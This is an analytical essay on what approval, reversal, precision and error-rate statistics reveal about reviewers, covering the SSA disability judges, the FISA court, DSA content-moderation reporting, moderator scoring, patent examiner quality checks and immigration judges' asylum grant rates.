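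The approval rate was useful in this case. The investigation began after a May 2011 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Disability-Claim Judge Has Trouble Saying 'No'". The agency had the same approval figures, but its managers told the 2012 auditors that they did not monitor approval rates because they thought doing so would interfere with judges' independence.

Other signs pointed to fraud more directly. In the 2010 fiscal year Daugherty decided 42% of Conn's cases, or roughly 830, which would be nearly two-thirds of all the cases Daugherty decided. Assigning cases by rotation would not have produced that share. The House Oversight Committee's *Systemic Waste and Abuse at the Social Security Administration* (2014) reports that an internal review of 128 randomly chosen Daugherty decisions found only one hearing longer than five minutes. Colleagues had complained about him for decades.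 The Kingsport judge had almost the same approval rate, but the auditors did not accuse that judge of fraud.

Even a judge who approves everyone will be right about the claimants who deserve approval. When the agency re-examined the cases of about 1,800 of Conn's clients, about 53% kept at least some of their benefits, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The other 47% were not necessarily wrongly approved. Many people never came to their new hearings because they expected to lose or did not understand the process, according to a later report by the Associated Press (2018). The agency had also excluded evidence from Conn's doctors. In November 2018, a federal appeals court concluded that the re-examination process violated claimants' constitutional and statutory protections, the Social Security Administration told its staff.

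The mass re-examination also harmed claimants. In 2015 the government suspended the benefits of hundreds of Conn's clients, then restored the payments until each client could have a hearing. A few people killed themselves in the meantime, and their families blamed the stress of losing the payments. The evidence against Daugherty was overwhelming, but it did not show which claimants were disabled.

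### An audit of 44 judges

In January 2014 the leaders of a House committee asked the Social Security Administration's (SSA) inspector general to look at judges who decided many cases and approved most of them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identified 44 who had closed at least 700 cases and approved at least 85% of claims in any two financial years from 2007 to 2013. Together they had approved about 180,000 claims. The auditors drew 275 of these approvals at random and sent the ones that worried them to the agency's quality division.

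| Measure | Approvals, out of 275 |
|---|---|
| Auditors saw a quality problem | 216 |
| Quality division agreed that the decision was legally insufficient or not fully supported | 128 |
| Would have ended in refusal or dismissal (estimate) | 38 |
| Quality division would have refused the claim outright | 5 |

From the same sample, a critic of the judges could say that 79% of their approvals were flawed, and a defender could say that 2% were clearly wrong.

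The figure of 38 is an estimate that includes the five clear refusals. Another 29 come from the 108 cases that the division would have sent back to the judge for a new decision. In an earlier review, 27% of the cases returned to these judges had ended in refusal or dismissal, and the auditors applied that rate to the 108. The last four come from applying the overall error rate to 28 cases with missing files. From the 38, the auditors estimated that the 44 judges had wrongly approved about 24,900 claims, at a cost of about $2 billion.

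The auditors did not draw a comparable sample from ordinary judges, so the 79% and the $2 billion show little about whether these 44 were unusual. A reviewer who looks for weak reasoning in any judge's files will find some. The quality division would have let 88 of the 216 criticised decisions stand.

In a separate review in the 2011 financial year, the division checked a random sample of approvals from all judges before the agency paid anyone. It sent back 17% of the sample, but 32% of the approvals by the 44 judges. After the judges decided those cases again, about 4% of all the sampled approvals became refusals or dismissals, compared with about 9% for the 44. The screen therefore found a group whose approvals were wrong about twice as often as usual, though ordinary judges would have made nearly half as many mistakes in the same number of approvals.

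The 44 judges may also have been right to approve some claimants whom their colleagues would have refused. The average judge approved about 70% of claims at the time, so a judge who approved 85% of similar claims let through 15 more in every 100. If the average judge were always right, all 15 would be mistakes, which is about 18% of the generous judge's approvals. The audit's estimate was 14%. Either some of the extra claimants deserved their benefits, or the audit's reviewers were lenient. The reviewers may have been lenient, because they tested whether the evidence supported the decision, and in a borderline case the evidence can support either approval or refusal.

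The 2014 screen checked only for wrongful approvals, so a judge who refused people without reading their files would have passed it every year. In the 2010 financial year, one judge in Shreveport, Louisiana, made 1,274 decisions and refused three-quarters of the claims, while the other judges there averaged 504 decisions. Those judges also refused most claims, so this judge may have been efficient and correct.

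### What happened to the outliers

The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges from Our February 2012 Report* (2017) followed up on the 24 judges whom the auditors had studied in 2012, 12 with very high approval rates and 12 with very low ones. By the 2016 financial year, nine had left the agency, one had become a senior attorney and one was on administrative leave. Of the other 13, six still had extreme rates and seven did not.

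Two reviews found that the decisions of the judge on leave did not follow agency policy, and the judge had training after each. A third review found the same problems in 2014, and the agency asked for the judge's removal. Another judge's approval rate fell from 96% to 76% after two reviews and training. The national average fell by 12 points in the same period, so only about eight points of the fall were specific to that judge. The fall alone does not show whether the judge became more careful or only more cautious about approving claims.

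In the 2023 financial year, judges' approval rates still ranged from 6% to 95%, with an average of 57%, but the number of judges who approved more than 70% of claims had fallen by two-thirds since 2010. For *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025), the SSA Office of the Inspector General asked 27 employees in nine hearing offices about the causes of the variation. Twelve said that judges interpret the same evidence differently. Nine mentioned access to healthcare, because claimants with better medical care have more medical records, and seven mentioned the local population, because heavy industry causes injuries that are easier to prove.

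The last two explanations can account for little of the gap, because they apply to a whole area and so should raise or lower the rates of everyone in an office. The 12 most generous judges approved about 90% of claims and the 12 strictest about 15%, but their offices averaged about 60% and 55%, respectively. Location therefore explains perhaps six points of the 75-point gap. The rest must come from the judges or from differences between their cases within an office. In one office, a judge who approved 91% of claims worked alongside one who approved 21%.

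The auditors concluded that an extreme rate alone does not indicate wrong decisions. They relied on the Appeals Council, which reviews judges' decisions inside the agency and had found the 24 judges' decisions "generally accurate". The council's finding is weak support for that conclusion. The council agreed with most of these judges more than 70% of the time, but in 2013 the agency had set a goal of 85%. For some of the judges, the council had reviewed only a handful of decisions, and for one only two. The council also asks whether substantial evidence supports a decision and whether the judge made a legal error, so it could uphold two judges who decided the same claim in opposite ways. The agency also reviewed 12 of the 24 judges more closely and found unsupported findings and incomplete records, but the auditors did not check whether those reviews were right.

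The link between generosity and speed had weakened by 2023. In 2010, nine of the 12 most generous judges decided more cases than average, but in 2023 only three did. This may be because the agency set no minimum number of cases for judges to close in 2023, so they had less reason to save time by approving claims.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An extreme rate is most useful when colleagues handle similar cases and each has decided hundreds of them. Even then, most of the people flagged for an extreme rate may be careful reviewers. Suppose 25 of 1,250 judges hardly read their files, and 20 of them have approval rates of at least 85%, as do 100 of the 1,225 careful judges. If every judge with a rate that high is flagged, only one flagged judge in six is careless. Suppose judges are flagged only if they also close at least 700 cases a year, and that 15 of the 20 careless judges do so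 but only 10 of the 100 careful ones. Then 15 of the 25 judges still flagged are careless.

The second condition lets ten careless judges go unnoticed. It also helps less if careful judges who show one signal tend to show the other, as may have happened in 2010, when approvals were quicker to write. A signal with a separate cause is better. After the Huntington case, the agency began to track how often a judge decides cases from the same lawyer and how often a judge decides without a hearing. Its policy is never to review a judge closely because of the approval rate alone.

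A second signal can also mislead. In 2012 the auditors found that 59% of one generous judge's cases came from a single representative, when rotation should have produced about 11%. The judge said this was a coincidence. He explained that the representative had requested many decisions without a hearing, which the judge treated as a priority, and that the judge was unavailable for some other work. Someone has to read the cases to find out whether such an explanation is true.

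The number of cases a review needs depends on how bad the suspected problem is. In its closer reviews, the agency samples 60 to 120 decisions per judge. A judge with five or more wrong approvals out of 60 may look careless, but one with the ordinary 4% error rate would produce that result about one time in eleven. A judge with a 9% error rate would have fewer than five wrong approvals more than a third of the time. A sample of that size is much better at exposing someone like Charles Bridges, who approved 95% of his cases. According to the House Oversight Committee, an internal review found that the evidence could not support 60% of the decisions it sampled. Even for Bridges, a comparison group matters, since the quality division faulted 52% of the files (128 of 247) that it or the auditors could examine from the 44 judges.

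### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has 11 federal judges who decide, mostly in secret, whether the government may monitor suspected foreign agents. Usually only the government appears before them. From 1979 to 2012 the judges refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2013, soon after Edward Snowden leaked documents about US surveillance. Critics called the court a rubber stamp. Its approval rate of 99.97% was higher than Daugherty's.

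Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, replied in letters to senators that the approval rate left out most of the court's work. The government usually sends a draft about a week in advance, and the court's lawyers question it. The government can rewrite the application or drop it, and the published statistics counted only final versions. In October 2013 Walton reported that 24.4% of the applications from July to September had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. The Justice Department's figures for 2012 showed changes to only 40 of nearly 1,800 applications, or about 2%.

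Walton also pointed out that judges who authorise wiretaps in ordinary criminal cases had refused only 5 of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012. This suggests that near-total approval is normal where judges hear only from the government, whose lawyers choose which cases to bring, but it does not show that either group of judges is careful.

Since a reform in 2015, the federal courts have published their own count, which includes partial refusals and changes. In 2018 the surveillance court received 1,318 applications. It granted 985 as proposed, modified 261, refused 42 in part and refused 30 completely. Critics can point out that it refused only 2% outright, and defenders that it changed or refused at least part of 25%. Neither figure shows how many applications deserved refusal, and no second court decides similar applications that could be used for comparison.

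Checks of the application files provided more informative evidence. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Four different judges had approved them. The inspector general then examined 29 other applications. The FBI could not find the supporting files for four, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. The Justice Department later counted 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of the errors material.

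These errors are better evidence of how carefully the FBI worked than of how carefully the judges did, because the judges normally see the FBI's account of the evidence and not the records behind it. Even a judge who read every page and demanded changes to a quarter of the applications would have approved one that misreported an informant's statements, because the record of those statements was in an FBI file.

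## Appeals, reversals and accuracy scores in content moderation

Social media platforms make far more decisions than any court. Between July and December 2025, eight of them sent an EU database records of 630 million decisions to restrict posts, accounts or adverts, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

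Software scans most posts when they go up. It can remove a post at once, send it to a human moderator or do nothing. Moderators also review posts that users report. Posts stay up by default, and most never reach a person. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, about 0.5% of uploads, and software took down 153 million of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale?*, examined 439 million decisions by eight platforms in Europe and found that software had enforced the vast majority.

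In content moderation, a bad case is a post that breaks the rules, which are nearly always the platform's own. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced a platform's terms rather than the law, according to Creatives Unite's *DSA* (2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms publish regular reports on their content moderation. The best-known figures in these reports are the numbers of posts that platforms removed, decisions that users appealed, and appealed decisions that platforms reversed.

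### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall, or the catch rate s, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform removed.

Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts break the rules, and that a platform removes 6,000 of them along with 600 innocent posts. Its recall is 60%. Its precision is 6,000 out of 6,600, or 91%. The false rejection rate f is 600 out of 990,000, or 0.06%. The same mistakes can look common or rare depending on which figure is quoted. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one in ten of its removals was wrong, and that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts.

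Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 5,000 of the million posts broke the rules and the platform made errors at the same rates as before, it would remove 3,000 of them and about 600 innocent posts, so its precision would fall to 83%.

A platform can reduce its wrong removals by removing less content. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that Meta counted about 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, after a year of trying to allow more speech. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes. If the platform in the example removed half as many posts of each kind, it would make 300 wrong removals instead of 600, with the same precision, but it would miss 7,000 rule-breaking posts instead of 4,000.

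### Does anyone publish them?

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Max Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute who used to work on safety data at Canva, argues that the DSA requires platforms to report the wrong numbers. The paper separates operational metrics, such as removals, appeals and reversals, which count what a platform did, from evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, which require a person to judge whether the platform was right.

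Davy gives the example of nudity on Meta's platforms. In one quarter of late 2024, Meta acted on 66.6 million pieces of nudity content, about twice as many as in the quarter before. Users might have posted more of it, or Meta might have become better at finding it or removed more innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta removed more innocent posts, but it doesn't show how many, because some people are much more likely to appeal than others.

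In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Facebook replied that ambiguous posts would complicate such measures, although Davy writes that the company already used them internally.

Davy also wrote that Meta published no estimate of its precision, which is no longer true. In December 2025 Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of the content that Meta acted on as breaking the rules or not. The figures cover decisions by software and by people, and most kinds of enforcement. They are averages, so they can hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more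 than doubled wrong removals for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

EU rules also go further than Davy allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires accuracy, precision and recall for automated removals, and the largest platforms first had to report them for the second half of 2025. Davy had dismissed the DSA's one evaluative requirement, "indicators of accuracy" for automated moderation, because the information published under it had been close to meaningless. His complaint still holds for human reviewers, whose accuracy platforms may report but don't have to.

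### What the first figures mean

Trujillo and colleagues collected the figures. In the table, accuracy is the share of all the software's decisions that were right, including decisions to leave a post alone. The last column is a calculation from the other three. If they all describe the same set of posts, the share of that set that broke the rules must be

b = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision)/precision].

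The top line is the share of decisions that were wrong. The bottom line is the number of mistakes per rule-breaking post, with misses listed before wrong removals.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rule-breaking share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |
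| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Accuracy is close to useless when few posts break the rules. YouTube's software was right 98.9% of the time while catching about one rule-breaking item in 700. If 1% of the items broke the rules, a program that never removed anything would have been right 99% of the time. YouTube's figures cover only its automated moderation, and people may catch much of what the software misses.

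TikTok's figures have the opposite problem. It removes about one video in 200, yet its figures imply that 96% of the videos they were based on broke the rules. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* probably explains why. The article says TikTok reported that software had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions later proved accurate. These match TikTok's recall and precision, so its "recall" looks like the share of known violations that software handled alone. Violations that nobody noticed would not lower that figure, although recall is meant to count them.

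Snapchat's accuracy, precision and recall figures cannot all describe the same set of posts, because that precision and recall would mean an accuracy of at least about 90%. Platforms may have averaged the results of several programs, or used different samples for different measures.

A change in how accuracy is defined can also look like a change in quality. TikTok (2025) claimed an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. Its figure for the next half year, on the EU's new template, was 91.8%. The implied error rate rose about tenfold, from 0.8% to 8.2%, but nothing suggests that its moderation became that much worse.

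### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users had appealed through their internal systems since the DSA took effect, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This rate covers only decisions that someone challenged, so it is not an error rate for all decisions. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* treated an earlier reversal rate as an error rate. Users had challenged 16 million removals by Meta and TikTok in the second half of 2024 and won 35% of the challenges, and the article concluded that more than a third of the platforms' decisions had been unjustified.

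Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If 40% of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 40 of 85 decisions, or 47%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

The reversal rate can also change when the error rate doesn't. If the platform adds an easy "appeal" button and 20% of users whose content was rightly removed now press it, there are 40 justified appeals among 220, and the reversal rate drops to 18%. A manager judged on reversals would therefore benefit from unjustified appeals.

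In general, the odds that an appeal leads to a reversal are the odds that a removal was wrong, multiplied by how many times likelier innocent users are to appeal than rule-breakers. In the example, the odds of an error are 1 to 9 and innocent users are eight times as likely to appeal, so the odds of a reversal are 8 to 9. With the same factor of eight, the Commission's 30% reversal rate implies an error rate of about 5%. If everyone is equally likely to appeal, the error rate is 30%. If spammers appeal routinely and rule-breakers are twice as likely to appeal as innocent users, it is 46%. No platform publishes this factor, and it surely differs between platforms.

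The result also depends on careful appeals. A platform whose appeals staff confirmed every decision unread would have a reversal rate of zero.

The reversal rate depends on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 3,488 user appeals, rejected 3,935 and set aside 865 as duplicates. Its reversal rate was 42% with the duplicates and 47% without them.

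Reversals are more useful as a share of all removals. TikTok put back 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.8%. If it was right to put them back, at least about 4.8% of its removals were wrong, and more if some users never appealed wrongful removals. That is twice the 2.4% error rate implied by TikTok's EU precision figure. The EU figure covers a different region and period, and only automated decisions, but the gap is a reason to ask how TikTok confirms that those decisions are correct.

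### Appeals Centre Europe

Users who lose a platform's internal appeal, or don't trust it, can take the dispute to an independent body certified under the DSA. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff look at the post and decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account, but the platform doesn't have to accept their decision.

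Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions made from April 2025 to March 2026. After seeing the content, the Centre disagreed with the platform in 1,714 cases and agreed in 1,193. In the other 7,378, the platform did not send the content, and the Centre decided for the user by default. The report's headline figure, disagreement in 59% of cases, excludes these defaults. With them included, users won 88% of cases. The Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform in 17% of all decisions.

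The 59% also combines two opposite mistakes. The Centre disagreed with 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the decisions to leave a post up. The table shows how often it disagreed in five areas.

| Policy area | Platform removed the post | Platform left the post up |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
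| Adult nudity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |

The pattern for restricted goods such as drugs and guns is what an overly strict platform would produce, and the row for hate speech looks more like the result of excessive leniency. Where the Centre often disagrees both with removals and with decisions to leave content up, as with violence, the problem may be a lack of skill.

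These rates depend on who brought the disputes. Reported hate speech that platforms left up makes up about half of the cases the Centre reviewed, and without it the overall rate of disagreement falls from 59% to 48%. Three campaign groups, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases and won 68% of them. The Centre explains that such groups are often building data sets to show that platforms have a systematic problem. This gives them a strong reason to submit clear violations, so the 70% disagreement rate for reported hate speech doesn't show how much of it platforms leave up by mistake. It is still strong evidence that platforms leave up many posts that an outside reader finds plainly against their rules. The Slovak group won 84% of its cases, most of them about hate speech in Slovak. The Centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, blamed limited language expertise,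 weak attention to context, and users who disguise slurs with symbols, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* (2026).

The platforms' objections, as the Centre reports them, are mostly procedural. They say they cannot find the content, or that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside the dispute process. YouTube says the DSA does not cover comments. Hughes said platforms often cite "operational limitations" in disputes about suspended accounts. In the three groups' cases, the platforms rejected most of the Centre's decisions or did not answer, and the Centre knows of only a handful that they carried out.

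Facebook's 2019 reply to its experts raises a better objection, that many posts are ambiguous and two careful readers can disagree about them. If only evenly balanced cases reached the Centre, it would disagree with platforms about half the time, and its 52% disagreement rate on removals, from almost 600 cases, is consistent with that. Ambiguity explains the 70% rate across 1,433 cases much less well. Either the platforms were wrong in many of those cases, or the Centre reads the hate speech rules more strictly than they do.

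### How moderators are scored

Precision describes a whole platform, but the companies that employ moderators also score each of them. *The Trauma Floor* (Casey Newton, The Verge, 2019) describes one such system, used for people who moderated Facebook in Phoenix for the contractor Cognizant. A quality checker reviewed 50 or 60 of the roughly 1,500 decisions a moderator made in a week, and Facebook's own staff then reviewed some of the checker's decisions. The accuracy target was 95%. A moderator who rightly removed a post but gave the wrong reason lost marks.

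A weekly sample of 50 posts is small for a 95% accuracy target. A moderator whose decisions match the checker's 95% of the time on average will miss the target in 46% of weeks, and one whose decisions match 90% of the time on average will meet it in 11% of weeks.

One moderator told Newton that the score measured only agreement. If he and the checker both let through an obvious heroin sale, his decision would count as correct. Such a score also falls when the moderator is right and the checker is wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and they err independently, they agree on only 90.5% of yes-or-no decisions. To agree on 95%, both must be right more than 97% of the time.

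A moderator therefore has an incentive to predict the checker's decisions. If the rules allow a certain kind of joke but the checker always removes it, a moderator who applies the rules loses marks, while one who has learned the checker's habits removes the joke and keeps a good score. Moderators in Phoenix tried to reach a consensus on difficult posts, such as pictures from a mass shooting, and managers sometimes had to tell them that they had settled on the wrong answer. Consensus raises scores whether or not the shared answer is right. Scores also rise if the checker can see the moderator's decision and goes along with it, which a blind second review prevents.

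Accuracy scores are a poor guide to how carefully moderators work, even when the people checking their decisions make no mistakes. In a queue where 5% of posts break the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up without looking scores 95%.

Figures on how often trained people agree are harder to find. Meta has two people label some of the samples behind its precision figure and asks a third to settle any disagreement, but its description doesn't include how often they disagree. Its prevalence figures suggest that the labels can shift a good deal. Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, by having staff label samples. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributed the rise to better training and new review procedures.

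Untrained people agree much less. In 2016, Ross, Rist and colleagues asked internet users whether individual messages were hate speech. Agreement was very low, and showing people a definition first didn't improve it. Professional moderators have longer rules and more practice, so they presumably agree more.

### What the auditors tested

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. The accounting firm EY carried out nine of the audits. Auditors read internal documents, interviewed staff and compared samples from the platforms' published reports with the platforms' own data. They did little testing independent of what the platforms gave them, and few compared the published reports with the EU database. They still found material inaccuracies in nearly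 every platform's disclosures.

Some audits also sampled moderation decisions to check whether the platform had followed the required procedure. These checks don't establish whether the post broke the rules, so they don't measure precision or recall. A moderator can remove a post that broke no rules and still pass, having sent the user a reason and offered an appeal.

The auditors had to give "reasonable assurance", which means stating positively that the information was materially correct. But the EU had set no benchmarks, so each auditor had to decide how much error was too much. Zornetta cites a case in which the auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X gave researchers the data access the law requires, while the European Commission had accused X in preliminary charges of failing to do so.

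Later audits have gone better, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* (2026), but content moderation and transparency reporting were still weak areas. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly describing its own work.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) pointed out that outsiders can check the new reports against the database because both now use the same categories. Trujillo and colleagues did this for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' posts for breaking its terms, but the database held only 170,000. X reported 21 million, and the database held none. Nearly all of X's roughly 220,000 entries were about AI-generated or manipulated media. In them, X recorded that it had used no automation and had acted on the day of posting, which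 the researchers consider implausible. A reversal rate or precision figure is hard to trust when a platform's two counts of its own removals differ by a factor of 170.

Two matching counts could still both be wrong. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that regulators and approved researchers obtain the moderated posts themselves, which the DSA allows on request, classify them again with AI, and compare the results with the platform's records. This could expose wrong removals if someone first measured the AI's own mistakes. It would miss posts that the platform should have removed but left alone, because it covers only posts the platform acted on.

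## How reviewers and their managers adapt to being measured

A reviewer's figures are easiest to interpret when nobody has a reason to change them. Once a figure affects someone's pay, promotion or job, people look for ways to improve it, sometimes in ways that have nothing to do with reviewing better. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Facebook's moderators, for example, could raise their accuracy scores by learning to predict their checker's decisions. Managers adapt too, because their own superiors look at the figures.

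### Who picks the work to be checked

GAO's April 2025 report examined several ways the US patent office checks its examiners' work. At that time, a supervisor had to review at least two of each examiner's office actions every quarter for "clear errors", meaning mistakes that the office could not have accepted in the circumstances. An examiner issues about 140 office actions a year, so the eight required reviews cover about 6% of them.

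The office does not require supervisors to choose the actions at random, and its guidance lets them review any finished work, however it came to their attention. One examiner told GAO that their supervisor let them choose which actions to submit, and that they made sure to do a good job on those. This is one person's account. An official said that some departments expect random selection and that the office offers supervisors tools for it.

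Letting examiners choose which actions their supervisor reviews could have a large effect on the errors found. Suppose an examiner makes a clear error in one action out of five. Eight actions drawn at random would include at least one error 83% of the time. If the examiner chose the eight in advance and polished them, they would include none, even if the other 132 had as many errors as before.

### A score that is hard to fail

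Examiners at pay grade 12 and above must have an error rate of no more than 6.49% to be rated "fully successful" or better. The office calculates this rate by dividing the number of reviews in which the supervisor charged a clear error by all the actions the examiner issued that year, including those nobody checked. Unchecked work therefore counts as error-free. The table shows the result for an examiner who issues 140 actions.

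| Actions reviewed | Reviews with a clear error | Office's error rate | Errors as a share of reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.7% | 12.5% | Passes |
| 8 | 8 | 5.7% | 100% | Passes |
| 9 | 9 | 6.4% | 100% | Passes |
| 10 | 10 | 7.1% | 100% | Fails |

An examiner fails only with ten or more errors, and fewer than 20% of examiners had ten or more reviews in any year from 2021 to 2023. Since October 2025, supervisors have had to examine at least 16 of each examiner's actions a year in depth. If the office has kept the formula and the limit, an examiner could still pass with clear errors in nine of the 16.

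To repair the score, the office would have to divide errors by the number of reviews and also check far more of each examiner's work. With only eight reviews, a single error gives a rate of 12.5%, so anyone with one error would fail. An examiner who makes clear errors in only 5% of actions would fail about one year in three by bad luck.

Supervisors can also leave errors out of the calculation. Several errors in one action count as one, and a supervisor who finds a clear error may coach the examiner instead of charging it. Officials experienced with these reviews told GAO that they usually coach the first time or two and charge an error only if the examiner keeps making it.

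In the 2023 financial year, about 84% of examiners received one of the top two quality ratings, "outstanding" or "commendable". Government guidance reserves "outstanding" for "rare, high-quality performance" and "commendable" for unusually good work. In 2022, the office had made both ratings easier to get by raising the error rates it allowed for them. It also pays bonuses for output and speed but not for quality. One examiner told GAO that people can keep their jobs after being marked down for quality, but lose them if they miss their output targets.

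### Corrections in one direction

The office also has a sounder check, in which specialists in a separate quality unit review about 12,000 randomly chosen office actions a year, roughly 1% of the total, for compliance with patent law. The office reports the results to Congress and ties managers' bonuses to them.

In 2023, 92% to 98% of the actions complied with each of the four legal requirements for a patent, depending on the requirement. Only 84% complied with all four, and the office set goals for each requirement but not for meeting all of them at once. A reader who saw only the separate rates would probably guess that about one action in twenty is defective, when it is closer to one in six.

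The head of the quality unit can reopen a finished review and change its result. Excluding technical corrections, GAO found 41 such changes between October 2020 and May 2024, and 39 of them changed the result from non-compliant to compliant. For 30 of the 41, managers had not recorded the reason in the review log.

The unit completed about 44,000 reviews in that period, so these 39 changes raised the published compliance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bigger problem is that the unit rarely rechecks reviews that found nothing wrong. If one in fifty of those reviews missed an error, specialists would have made about 700 mistakes in the same period, and the unit would have found almost none.

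Officials gave GAO several explanations. The unit's policy is not to raise new problems after it has sent a review to the examiner's department. It finds specialists who are stricter than their colleagues more easily than those who are more lenient, because most reviews find no fault. A department that pointed out a missed error would lower its own score. A specialist who does not want managers to reopen a review therefore has a reason to find fewer errors.

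The patent office accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. It said it would reconsider how supervisors select work and when an error should count towards a rating, document changes to results better, and validate compliant and non-compliant reviews equally. It also reported 27% fewer non-compliant actions in 2023 than in 2020, after giving examiners more time. That is a fall of 724, far more than the 39 changes to results could explain.

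Officials also defended some of the practices. One said that supervisors' reviews exist to help examiners improve, and that charging every error can discourage them. This is a good reason to coach examiners after a first mistake instead of charging an error, but the error rate then mostly counts repeated mistakes and doesn't measure the share of work that is wrong. GAO did not assess the quality of examiners' work, but its findings show that the supervisors' scores could not have exposed bad work.

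### Asylum judges and a falling grant rate

Reviewers can also change their decisions to suit their employer. This may have happened in the US immigration courts, where judges decide whether people who fear persecution in their home countries can stay. These judges work for the Justice Department, and the attorney general can hire and fire them.

Judges granted asylum in over 50% of cases earlier in Joe Biden's presidency and in 32% by its end, according to *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyses government records. In June 2026, under Donald Trump, they granted it in 5.5% of cases, or 771 of more than 14,000 decisions.

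Part of the fall comes from turnover among judges. TRAC counted 279 judges who were fired or resigned in the 2025 and 2026 financial years, about 38% of the number employed at the end of 2024. Under Biden, about 5% left each year. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Are Getting Fired as Trump Pursues Immigration ‘Purge’* (2025) reported about 100 cuts by mid-December 2025. A union that has represented the judges said many of the cuts were in liberal areas.

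The Justice Department fired at least seven immigration judges in New York on 1 December 2025. They had granted asylum or other relief in 85.5% of cases on average, more than 20 percentage points above the city's average before Trump took office (Schuettler, 2025, *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*). Of the 18 New York judges who left in 2025, 12 had represented immigrants earlier in their careers, and judges with that background grant asylum more often. The department could therefore have selected by background and produced much the same list, so the firings do not prove that it chose judges for their grant rates.

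The new judges had different instructions. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg Law report based on people familiar with the training. Officials reportedly told the recruits to grant asylum only in rare circumstances and advised them to deny it without hearings. Many of the recruits were military lawyers on short appointments, with a few weeks of training. Since September 2025, judges have had a target of four to six cases a day, up from about three.

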